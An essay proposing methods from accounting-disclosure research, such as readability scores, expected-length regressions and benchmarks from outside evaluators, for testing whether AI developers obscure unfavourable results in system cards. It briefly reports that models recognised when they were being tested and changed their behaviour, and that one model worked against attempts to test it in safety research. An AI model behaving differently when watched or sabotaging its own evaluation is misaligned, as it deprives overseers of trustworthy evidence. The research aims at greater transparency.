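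Li had expected a weak link, because a company's losses appear in the accounts in its annual report and difficult prose can do little to hide them. Managers would have a better reason to write obscurely if they wanted to hide from investors that a good year was unlikely to last. Profits did fade faster at companies with harder reports, by enough to matter to an investor. But Li found little evidence that companies used difficult language to hide that losses would continue.

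Li also tried word lists from research on lying. Liars tend to use fewer first-person pronouns and fewer words such as "except" and "but". Companies with low earnings used more of both, the opposite of what the obfuscation hypothesis would predict if the lists worked for annual reports.

Li needed tens of thousands of reports to detect the small effect on Fog, and frontier developers have published far fewer system cards. Comparing the readability of whole cards would therefore probably show no effect, even if some developers were obfuscating. Comparing passages within a card is more promising, because one card can contain dozens of results, some good and some bad.

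### Result, motive and control

Low earnings are bad news to nearly everyone who reads an annual report. The closest equivalent in a system card is a safety score worse than the predecessor's, but some results are good and bad at once. A model that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse more harmless ones. A jump in hacking skill worries some readers and impresses others, and a developer may want both groups to notice it. Results on dangerous capabilities therefore belong in a separate category. Coders should also decide which results are unfavourable using only the tables, before they read the text, because an apologetic paragraph could influence the label.

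It is less clear that developers gain when readers miss a bad result. Li found no link between a report's readability and the company's share returns over the next four years, and concluded that managers' benefit from complex reports "remains a puzzle". Readers of a system card can often find the bad score in a table, but a busy customer or official may read only the summary.

Li tested for motive by looking at managers' unexercised stock options, which give them a reason to delay bad news. The link between difficult text and short-lived profits was stronger in companies whose managers held more of these options. For system cards, a researcher could compare results that would delay a release or require more expensive safeguards with equally bad results that would do neither. If developers described the first group less clearly, that would be fairly good evidence of motive.

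Developers choose most of the wording in their cards, but have more freedom in some places than in others. Li found the link between earnings and Fog mainly in the section where managers discuss the year in their own words, and it was much weaker in the notes to the accounts. The link between earnings and length was stronger in the notes. In a system card, the summary and the reasoning behind the release decision resemble the managers' discussion, while the standard entries for each test are closer to the notes.

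Outsiders can also limit a developer's control. One day after publishing the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an AI welfare nonprofit, to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

### Whether bad news takes more explaining

The main objection to Li's interpretation is that bad news may simply be harder to explain. Bloomfield (2008), in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, assesses several explanations for Li's results and looks at three years of one company's reports to see what might make them long. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, cite Bloomfield for the view that a company may need complex language to describe its transactions and strategy.

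This objection applies at least as strongly to system cards. One sentence is enough to report that a model's resistance to attacks rose from 71 to 74 percent, but if it fell from 74 to 71, readers will want to know why, and whether a safeguard outside the model makes up for it. A developer that answered these questions would write a longer passage, with more caveats, than one that ignored them.

Lo, Ramos and Rogo (2017), in *Earnings management and annual report readability*, studied companies that had probably adjusted their accounts to beat the previous year's earnings. These companies had good news to report, so their managers' discussions should have been easy to read, but they were more complex. The objection can't easily explain this pattern, and Lo and colleagues conclude that obfuscation is part of the reason.

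The nearest equivalent would be a model that falls just short of a danger threshold. But a result close to a threshold is uncertain, and an honest developer would need more words and hedges to explain it. Longer, more hedged text would therefore be weaker evidence of obfuscation in a system card than in an annual report.

Loughran and McDonald (2014) argue in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* that Fog is poorly suited to financial documents. They explain in their summary of the paper that the long words in annual reports are mostly ones like "company", "operations" and "management", which don't confuse investors. Fog would have the same problem with system cards, in which "evaluation", "capability" and "deployment" appear on nearly every page.

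They propose using the size of the report's file instead. Companies with larger files had more volatile share prices after publication, and analysts disagreed more about their prospects. But Loughran and McDonald don't expect file size to work well for other types of document, such as press releases. In a later review, *Textual Analysis in Finance* (2021), they suggest that researchers stop trying to measure readability and instead measure complexity more broadly.

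The amount of numbers in a text can also distort its Fog score. Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, found that writers use simpler words when a text contains more numbers, both in company reports and in newspaper articles that weren't about earnings. Most of the link between profits and readability disappeared once they controlled for the amount of numbers. In system cards, benchmark results are full of numbers and usually flattering, while judgements about risk contain fewer numbers and are more often worrying. The good news could therefore score as more readable on Fog even if the developer took equal care over both.

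A case from November 2026 shows how hard it is to separate difficult content from difficult writing. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports how often the model internally recognised that it was being tested and let this affect its behaviour. The share of test transcripts with a high score for this rose to 43 percent, from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The increase is unfavourable because a model that can recognise tests may behave better in them than in use.

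cheema finds the wording confusing and the results incomplete. Some of the confusion may be unavoidable, since the score depends on one system examining the model's internal workings and another grading what it finds. The other main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Complexity is a poor excuse for that omission, although Anthropic may not have had an estimate to publish.

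### Analysts and outside evaluators as a benchmark

Bushee and colleagues estimated how much complexity a subject requires by studying conference calls in which managers present quarterly results and then answer questions from financial analysts. The analysts are discussing the same business on the same call and have little reason to obscure it, so the complexity of their questions can serve as a benchmark for the managers' language.

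manager's Fog = Fog predicted from analysts' questions and the complexity of the business + remainder

The predicted part is the information component, and the remainder is the obfuscation component. Suppose the analysts' language and the type of business predict a Fog score of 16, but the manager's language scores 19. The method would attribute 16 points to the subject and 3 to obfuscation.

The remainder could also come from a rambling speaker, so Bushee and colleagues checked whether the two components had different consequences. They measured how easily investors could trade a company's shares, since trading tends to be harder when some people know much more than others. Trading was easier when the information component was larger and harder when the obfuscation component was larger, as one would expect if they had separated the two correctly.

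*Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* covered 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011, according to Arnold's (2018) digest of the same title. Typical values of the obfuscation component implied a fall of up to 12 percent in how easily the shares traded. The complex language of poorly performing companies was generally part obfuscation and part information, so counting all of it as obfuscation would have overstated the problem.

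Bushee and Huang (2024) used the same method to study later earnings growth in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*. The working paper, which covers almost 30,000 calls, found that companies with a larger obfuscation component had lower earnings growth the following year, while those with a larger information component had higher growth. This makes it less likely that the remainder is only a matter of speaking style, especially as the study compared each company with itself over time.

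For system cards, an outside evaluator's report on the same model could replace the analysts' questions. Evaluators have their own house style, so comparing the two texts directly would be misleading. A study could instead compare how much each writer's language changes between good and bad results:

excess words = (developer's words on bad results − developer's words on good results) − (evaluator's words on bad results − evaluator's words on good results)

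In this invented example, a developer and an evaluator both describe the same ten tests.

| | Average words per bad result | Average words per good result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 120 | 70 | 50 |
| Evaluator | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Of the 50 extra words, 40 seem to be needed to explain a bad result, which leaves an excess of 10. Without the evaluator's report, all 50 would look suspicious. The same subtraction would work for hedges, or for the number of STREAM details missing from each description.

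The benchmark depends on the evaluator's independence. An evaluator that relies on the developer for access to models might soften its own account of bad results, which would make the developer's account look normal. Analysts aren't fully independent either. Bushee and Huang assume that analysts ask more complex questions when managers engage with them, so managers partly influence the standard researchers judge them by.

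The two texts also have to describe the same model. thezvi contrasts Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach one of its autonomy thresholds with an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. But the estimate concerned a different internal model, and the version of the Mythos 5.2 line that METR tested was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. thezvi thinks the models are close enough for the criticism to hold. Even if they are, the dispute is about what the evidence shows, and a measure of wording could count an honest disagreement as evasion.

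### Which tests carry over

Some of the accounting tests need only published system cards. Others need information that developers or evaluators haven't released, and a few depend on share prices and have no sensible equivalent.

| Status | Pattern in company reports | Version for system cards | What to measure, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable now | Companies with lower earnings write longer and harder reports | Passages on scores worse than the predecessor's are longer or more hedged than passages on better scores | Words and hedges per result |
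| Testable now | A company puts good news in bullet points and bad news in ordinary prose | The summary leaves out more regressions than improvements | Share of each that appears in the summary |
| Testable with new data | Managers use more complex language than the analysts' questions and the business predict | The developer's account of a bad result is harder than the evaluator's | Excess words or hedges; more evaluators' reports on the same tests |
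| Testable with new data | The link is stronger where managers hold more stock options | The link is stronger for results that could delay a release | Records of what depended on each result |
| Testable with new data | Companies that probably adjusted their accounts to beat last year's earnings write more complex text | Passages on models just below a danger threshold are harder to read | Thresholds with published numbers |
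| Testable with new data | Companies with poor prospects report unusually few figures | Developers leave out bad results | A list of every test the developer ran |
| Testable with new data | Obscure language comes before lower earnings growth | Obscure passages come before corrections, incidents or failed attempts to repeat a test | Several years of follow-up |
| Not transferable | Shares become harder to trade when managers obfuscate | None | A system card has no market price |
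| Not transferable | Larger files go with more volatile share prices | None | No market price, and charts inflate the file size |

For the same reason, the trading strategy in *Lazy Prices* doesn't carry over. Some developers belong to listed companies, but a share price like Google's depends on far more than one model's card.

The comparison of bullet points with prose comes from *Consistency of Benchmark Performance Matters*, which examines companies that did well by one standard and badly by another. In its results for the last quarter of 2012, United Airlines reported an overall operating loss but put the good news in bullet points. The paper's example is an anecdote, but the comparison suits system cards well because the same company writes both passages for the same document, so differences in house style or deadlines between companies can't explain the contrast.

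Cheng, Fu and colleagues found that companies which reported fewer financial items than expected tended to have poor earnings later, and they interpret this as obfuscation. Li interpreted longer reports the same way. Both could be right, since a company can bury a fact in a long report or leave it out. But if long and short passages both count as evidence of hiding, no result could count against the obfuscation hypothesis. A study of system cards would have to specify beforehand which pattern it expected and where.

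The best measure to start with is probably the share of results that reach the summary. Suppose a card compares a new model with its predecessor on 30 safety tests, and the new model does better on 20 and worse on 10. If the summary mentions 12 of the improvements and 2 of the regressions, the shares are 60 percent and 20 percent. A developer could reply that the missing regressions were trivial. To check this, coders could rate how much each result matters without knowing whether it appeared in the summary, and then compare the shares only among results of similar importance.

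### The Simula analysis

The closest thing to such a study of a recent card is a qualitative one by the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The researchers compared Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the documents, not the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the main findings.

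Simula lists several safety results that were worse than before. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking malicious instructions hidden in other text, and the model handled self-harm risks less well. The card also reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its behaviour. Simula's summary gives this ratio without the underlying rates, and a rise from 0.1 percent to 0.7 percent would be much less alarming than one from 10 percent to 70 percent.

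The researchers complain that Anthropic reported these results "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They call this the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows.

The card's summary partly supports them. Anthropic begins its paragraph on safeguards by saying the new models generally perform similarly to earlier ones on prompts about usage rules, wellbeing and bias. Two sentences later, it reports "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It adds that changes to the Claude app's standing instructions largely dealt with the problem, though these wouldn't automatically protect people who use the model through another company's product.

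The reassuring sentence comes first, and the regression sentence gives no figures, but anyone who reads the summary will learn that the model got worse at something important. The Fog scores don't suggest an attempt to hide this either. By a hand count, the reassuring sentence scores about 21 and the regression sentence about 20, so the bad news is slightly easier to read. Two sentences can't establish a pattern, but they show why a study of this kind would need to look at sentence order and missing figures as well as reading difficulty.

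Simula also criticises a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* similarly complains that Anthropic's disclosure of the safeguard was "buried inside the model card". The reviewer approves of the safeguard operating on only 0.03 percent of queries, but argues that users will now suspect it whenever the model gives a strange answer. A study limited to test results would have missed this case, because it involves a policy that customers might dislike rather than a bad test score.

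Other cards report bad news prominently. Anthropic put its higher rating of misalignment risk in the opening summary of the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and an embarrassing result about malicious requests in the opening summary of the Opus 5.5 card. Supporters and critics of the company could each choose a card that supports their view, which is a good reason to count every regression in every card.

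Simula argues that the problem isn't specific to Anthropic, because OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable regressions. This is evidence that newer models from both companies have got worse on some safety tests, but showing that both companies played down the results would require comparing how each one presented them. Simula also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into the training data. Critics may therefore find more to object to in Anthropic's cards partly because the cards contain more information.

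### A forecast the tests could check

System cards will arguably get worse by default. As models become more dangerous, a developer that still wants to call the risk low will have to stretch the evidence further. Developers will also have stronger reasons to mislead readers, because governments will be more willing to intervene and a delay will hurt a developer more if rivals are close behind.

Cards could also get worse without any such motive. Developers may leave the writing to AI systems that are barely good enough to do it. They may test early versions of a model instead of the one they release, or base more of their case on trade secrets that outsiders can't examine.

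Some changes should improve the cards, though the forecast is that they won't improve them enough. AI systems could repeat more experiments and analyse more transcripts than people have time for. Developers may take more care with the cards as they become more important, and outsiders will have more reason to check them.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, so researchers could score the existing cards now and repeat the exercise every year.

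| If the main influence is | Passages on bad results | Passages on good results |
|---|---|---|
| A growing incentive to mislead | Become harder to find and follow, especially where a release depends on them | Stay about the same |
| Hurried or automated writing | Get worse | Get worse by about the same amount |
| More care and outside scrutiny | Become more detailed and closer to evaluators' accounts | Also become more detailed |

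A general decline in quality would thus be poor evidence of obfuscation. The gap in quality between the reporting of good and bad results would have to grow, and grow most where the developer had the most to lose.

None of these tests would detect a sincere error in a card. Employees may believe on flimsy evidence that a model is safe, and they could explain their belief in short, clear sentences with the bad results on the first page. To find such an error, a reader has to check the reasoning, for instance by asking the people who designed a test whether its result supports the developer's conclusion.

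The tests also need a published card. A developer that releases no card can't get a bad score, so outsiders who criticise only published cards would give companies a reason to publish less. Anyone who ranks system cards for obfuscation should rank developers that published none as the worst.

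## Baselines: what a change in wording should be compared with

The page counts of Anthropic's system cards have grown quickly since May 2025. Some of that growth may be padding, but the trend alone can't show it. Over the same period, models gained skills that earlier cards had little reason to discuss, developers added tests for those skills, and laws began to require reports on the most capable models. For these reasons, even a perfectly candid developer's cards would probably have grown.

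The baseline for such a developer is an expected value, and what matters is how far the actual card departs from it:

abnormal length = actual length − expected length

The same subtraction works for hedge density and specificity. Researchers can't observe the expected value directly, so they have to estimate it from other cards, other kinds of document, cards published before a law took effect, or another part of the same card.

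### Predicting the length of a card

A regression can estimate a card's expected length from facts about the model. It weights each fact so that the predictions fit the existing cards as closely as possible.

ln(words) = constant + a × ln(evaluations) + b × extra modalities + c × risk level + developer term + residual

Modalities are the kinds of material a model handles, such as text, images and sound. The risk level is 1 if the developer treats the model as having reached a high-risk threshold, and 0 if not. The developer term accounts for each developer's house style. The natural logarithm, ln, turns the effects into proportions, which makes sense because a new modality should add more words to a long card than to a short one. The residual is whatever the other terms don't predict, and it measures abnormal length.

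In this invented example, a is 0.5, b is 0.095 and c is 0.182. The table shows the steps for calculating the expected length of Model B's card.

| Fact about Model B's card | Added to ln(words) | Multiplies length by | Expected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 20 tests, text only, low risk, average developer | | | 20,000 |
| It covers 80 tests, not 20 | 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.693 | 2.00 | 40,000 |
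| The model also handles images | 0.095 | 1.10 | 44,000 |
| The model reached the high-risk threshold | 0.182 | 1.20 | 52,800 |
| This developer usually writes long cards | 0.223 | 1.25 | 66,000 |

Suppose the card has 79,200 words, 20 percent more than the expected 66,000. The same developer's card for Model A covered 20 tests of a low-risk, text-only model, so its expected length was 25,000 words, and it had 24,000. The developer's cards have therefore grown by a factor of 3.3. The growth expected from the facts in the table is a factor of 2.64, so only the remaining factor of 1.25 is abnormal.

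Developers control some of these inputs. If a developer adds 40 trivial tests, the expected length rises and the padding disappears from the residual. The developer term also hides habitual padding, because a company that has always padded its cards will get a large developer term and a residual near zero. The residual therefore shows only departures from a developer's own habits.

A positive residual isn't evidence of obfuscation either. In *Why are 10-K Filings So Long?*, Cazier and Pfeiffer (2016) divided the variation in the length of US annual reports into parts due to business complexity, repetition, and a remainder. The remainder was the largest part, and they attribute much of it to managers' discretion in responding to disclosure rules. Managers can use that discretion to explain a loss properly as well as to hide it.

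A researcher would test the obfuscation hypothesis by adding another input, such as the share of safety results that were worse than the predecessor's. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, did something similar with 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013. After allowing for size, debt, number of business lines and other traits, they found that loss-making companies wrote reports about 26 percent longer than profitable ones. The loss-making companies' reports were also less specific and harder to read. Dyer and colleagues consider this consistent with obfuscation.

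But all the inputs together explained only 37 percent of the variation in length. Even after accounting for company traits, reports grew nearly 4 percent longer each year, enough to almost double their length over the period. A study of system cards could easily leave a similar trend unexplained, and the rest of Dyer and colleagues' work shows why it would be a mistake to call that trend padding.

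### Annual reports and privacy policies

The median annual report in the sample grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Reports also became more repetitive and less specific, and they contained more boilerplate. A reader who saw only these trends might well have suspected that companies had more to hide.

Dyer and colleagues looked for the cause with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same documents and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group, or topic. Three of the 150 topics accounted for most of the growth.

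| Topic | Extra words in the median report | Related rule |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing assets, including those that have lost value | 4,317 | An accounting standard on fair value |
| Internal controls over financial reporting | 2,216 | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| Risks to the business | 2,093 | A required section on risk factors from 2005 |
| Customer accounts (the next largest) | 590 | None identified |

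Each of the top three topics grew sharply when its rule took effect. These topics also had more boilerplate and fewer specifics than the others, so the new rules explain part of the decline in quality as well as the growth. The three figures add up to about 8,600 words, far less than the growth of the median report. Medians for separate topics don't have to add up to the median for the whole, so it is hard to check the researchers' claim that the three topics explain "virtually all" of the increase from the table alone.

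Counting words by section would not have shown why the reports got longer. Companies discussed the new topics throughout their reports, so the major sections all grew at roughly the same rate.

*The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, a summary of the study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cautions that companies' choices in applying the rules may also have contributed to the growth. Companies for which a rule was less relevant often responded with generic, repetitive text. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from any one finding in such a broad study.

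Privacy policies are probably a closer comparison, since technology companies write them for the public and have reasons both to inform readers and to protect themselves. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, required companies to tell users much more about their data. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, compared policies that came to mention the GDPR with those that didn't. Between March and June 2018, policies in the first group grew by an average of 928 words and those in the second by 159, which gives an effect of 769 words.

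That estimate is likely to be too high, because Wagner sorted the policies by their wording. A company that added a long section on the GDPR automatically went into the first group, while one that rewrote its policy to comply but never named the law went into the second.

Wagner also counted "obfuscating words" such as "significant" and "mainly", which make statements less clear. The median number per policy rose 34 percent, from 227 in March 2018 to 304 in June 2020. But the share of sentences containing such a word kept rising slowly, as it had before, so the jump in the count came from longer policies. Without the earlier trend as a baseline, the law would appear to have made policies suddenly vaguer.

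A longer document has more chances to contain any given phrase, so growth in length can look like a change in wording. In *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020) found that the median policy grew from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019. They also found that the share of policies containing "may include" rose by 24 percentage points, and suggest that policies may be becoming more ambiguous. But if writers had always used the phrase at random, about once per 1,000 words, it would appear in 58 percent of 876-word policies and 78 percent of 1,522-word policies. Length alone could therefore produce most of an increase this large. A study of system cards that checked only whether each card contained "cannot rule out" would have the same problem.

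Evidence on specificity is mixed. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) compared each privacy policy with its own earlier version, so changes in the mix of websites could not affect the result. Policies on websites popular in the EU grew 35 percent longer on average, and those in a second, global set grew 25 percent longer. Software then scored how specifically each policy answered eight questions, such as what kinds of data the company shared. Averaged over the questions, about 25 percent of the EU policies became more specific and 23 percent became less specific.

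Linden and colleagues attribute the declines to companies covering more practices in more general terms. If system cards follow the same pattern, a new law will make them longer and broader, and many passages will become vaguer even if no developer has more to hide.

### Laws that start on a known date

If a law with a fixed start date causes a change in wording, the change should appear at that date, so researchers can use it as a break point. Three sets of rules now apply to reports on frontier models, or soon will.

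| Rules | Start date | What a report on a model has to contain | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Duties under the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | A description of the model, its risk tests and safeguards, any outside evaluations, and the reasons for judging the risk acceptable | The EU's AI Office; a public summary only where needed to assess or reduce the risks |
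| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Close to California's list, after amendments in 2026 | The public |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its full model reports are confidential, so it affects public system cards only indirectly, for instance if a developer adapts the same text for both.

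SB 53 bears more directly on system cards, because a developer can put the information it requires in a system card instead of a separate report (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law's text gives its aim as "to create more transparency". It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, models using very large amounts of computing power, with a separate category for large developers (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). California's governor signed it in September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States.

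SB 53 requires only summaries, so its direct effect on length should be small. A developer could fit everything it requires into a few pages. Anthropic's Opus system card grew from 150 pages in November 2025, before the law took effect, to 212 in February 2026, after it did. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 62 extra pages to the law.

A better design would also follow developers that the law doesn't cover:

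effect of the law = change at covered developers − change at other developers

SB 53 covers developers based on their computing power and revenue rather than what they write, so comparing covered developers with others avoids the flaw in sorting privacy policies by whether they mention the GDPR. But the covered developers' models are also gaining dangerous skills fastest, so their cards might have grown faster than others' even without the law. The expected-length model could adjust for some of that difference.

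Break points are also harder to locate when companies act early or late. More than 45 percent of the policies that Linden and colleagues studied changed between March and July 2018, a five-month window around a single deadline. The rules on AI have four relevant dates in 17 months, and developers knew about each one well in advance. If cards changed gradually from mid-2025 to early 2027, it would be hard to say which rule was responsible.

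Laws can change hedging as well as length. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a developer's lawyers a reason to replace "does not" with "we found no evidence that". If legal caution causes an increase in hedging, the increase should appear in reassuring statements about catastrophic risk, but not in results the law doesn't cover, such as coding test scores.

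### Good and bad results in the same card

Comparing passages within one card avoids many of these problems, because the developer, the date and the laws are the same for both.

The passages can still differ in subject. Developers report many of their good results in capability sections and many of their bad ones in safety sections, where the evidence is often less certain. The table gives hedges per 1,000 words in an invented card to show how this difference could mislead a researcher.

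| Section | Favourable results | Unfavourable results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 4 (72 hedges in 18,000 words) | 5 (10 in 2,000) | 1 |
| Safety | 11 (66 in 6,000) | 12 (144 in 12,000) | 1 |
| Whole card | 5.75 (138 in 24,000) | 11 (154 in 14,000) | 5.25 |

Across the whole card, the developer appears to hedge bad news almost twice as heavily as good news. Within each section, the gap is only 1 hedge per 1,000 words. Most of the overall gap arises because the bad results are mainly about safety, which this developer hedges heavily whether the results are good or bad.

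To compare wording, researchers should pair results on similar subjects. For example, they could pair a drop in a model's resistance to malicious instructions with an improvement of about the same size on another security test. Ideally, the two tests would have a similar number of attempts, because fewer attempts give weaker evidence, which justifies more hedging.

Even with pairing, a passage reporting a lower score may be longer because it takes words to explain why the score fell. An outside evaluator's report on the same tests could help to estimate how many. A researcher could also track the gap in length over time. If explaining bad news always takes about 40 extra words, the gap should stay roughly constant from card to card, so an increase to 80 words would need another explanation.

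### When a language model writes the draft

A developer that starts drafting its cards with a language model may change its word frequencies without meaning to change its message. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, studied this effect in the abstracts and titles of more than 2.9 million papers on the preprint site arXiv. As a baseline, they took the trend in each word's frequency from 2015 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and extended it to early 2026. These trends predicted the first ten months of 2022 reasonably well, but many words departed from them after that. For example, "the" and "of" became less common in abstracts.

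Geng and colleagues tested whether language models could have caused these shifts by having models from four companies rewrite 2,000 abstracts from 2022. The rewritten abstracts showed similar shifts, though these varied by model. "Delve" and "intricate", once typical of ChatGPT, are much rarer in the output of newer models. "Together" became less common in real abstracts, then more common, probably because older and newer models treat the word differently.

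The researchers treat the published text as a mixture of human and model writing. With one model, their formula simplifies to:

new frequency ÷ old frequency = human share + model share × (model's rate ÷ human rate)

Suppose a developer's staff use 10 hedges per 1,000 words, and a language model that hedges 1.5 times as often drafts 40 percent of the next card. Hedge density rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 per 1,000 words. If the developer then uses a model that hedges half as often as its staff for the same share of the text, the density falls to 8. The card would seem much more confident than the previous one, although only the drafting tool had changed.

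Word frequencies in academic abstracts can't show whether today's models hedge more or less than the people who write system cards. System cards also lack the baseline that Geng and colleagues used, a trend from before language models were in common use. Nearly all the cards are too recent to provide one, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and OpenAI published the GPT-4 card four months later.

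Researchers could instead repeat the rewriting experiment with passages that a developer confirms its staff wrote. They would have several models rewrite the passages and count the hedges before and after. They should test passages on good and bad results separately, because if models soften bad news more than good news, even the comparison within one card will reflect the models' habits. Developers could make this much easier by stating in each card which passages a language model drafted and which model drafted them.

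### How many cards a study would need

The small number of system cards limits all of these comparisons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have probably published between 60 and 120 full cards since 2022, depending on whether one counts addenda and separate framework reports. This is a rough estimate, and the calculation below assumes 80.

A power calculation shows how large a difference has to be before a study is likely to detect it. By convention, researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups:

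smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × spread × √(2 ÷ cards in each group)

The spread is the standard deviation of the differences between the actual ln(words) and the expected-length model's predictions. No figure exists for system cards, but the results of Dyer and colleagues imply a spread of about 0.48 for annual reports. At that spread, with 40 cards before a law and 40 after it, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × 0.48 × √(2 ÷ 40) = 0.30, or cards about 35 percent longer than expected. A study of this size would probably miss padding of 10 or 20 percent.

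Even that is optimistic, because developers reuse text and templates, so ten cards from one company provide less information than ten cards from ten companies. The table includes a case in which the 80 cards provide only as much information as 20 unrelated ones. For comparisons within a card, the table assumes 20 favourable and 10 unfavourable results per card, a spread of 0.6 in passage length, and a spread of 0.2 between cards in the true gap.

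| Comparison | Sample | Smallest detectable difference in length |
|---|---|---|
| Cards before and after a law | 40 and 40 | 35% |
| The same, with much repetition between cards | Equivalent to 10 and 10 | 82% |
| Good and bad results in the same card | 20 cards | 21% |
| Good and bad results in the same card | 80 cards | 10% |

Comparing passages within 20 cards is therefore more sensitive than comparing the total lengths of 80 cards, at least on these assumptions. It also takes more work, since someone has to find, classify and match 600 passages. A pilot study of five or six cards would show whether the assumed spreads are realistic.

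### Building a public corpus

Researchers could study privacy policies on a large scale because others had collected the texts. Amos and colleagues gathered more than a million policies from over 130,000 websites and shared them with other researchers. Most of the work was deciding what to include. They excluded summaries, incomplete policies and pages that only linked to a policy, and two people who independently labelled 100 documents agreed almost perfectly on which ones qualified. They later left another 160,941 policies out of their own analysis, including duplicates and pages from companies that sell unused web addresses.

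A corpus of system cards would be tiny by comparison, so people could check every file by hand. It would need:

- Every version of every card. Amos and colleagues took one snapshot every six months, but OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card after six days. An archive should save each card on the day of release and after every change, with the date.
- The documents published alongside the card, such as risk reports, with a note of which results are in which file.
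- Written rules for extracting text, which say what to do with menus, bookmarks, tables, captions, footnotes and transcripts. Wagner found that different programs for the same readability formula can give substantially different scores, so the rules should also name the software and its version.
- A hash of each original file and each extracted text. Two teams that get different word counts could then tell at once whether they had measured the same edition.
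- The facts that the expected-length model uses, including the number of tests, the modalities, the risk level and the laws in force on the release date.
- Labels for favourable and unfavourable results, with each coder's original decisions, so that others can calculate how often the coders agreed.

The researchers would also need to publish their plan before doing the analysis. Someone who tries ten unrelated measures on cards whose developers are hiding nothing has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one false alarm at the usual 5 percent level. Linden and colleagues used a stricter level when they tested several text measures at once. But a stricter level also makes real differences harder to detect, and a small sample already makes that difficult, so choosing one main measure in advance would be better.

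Many people likely to do such a study have already read the existing cards and know which passages look suspicious. They could use those cards to develop the word lists, estimate the spreads and practise the coding, then publish a dated plan and apply it only to cards released afterwards. The plan should name the main measure, the rule for choosing each predecessor, the smallest difference that would matter, and the result that would count as evidence against obfuscation.
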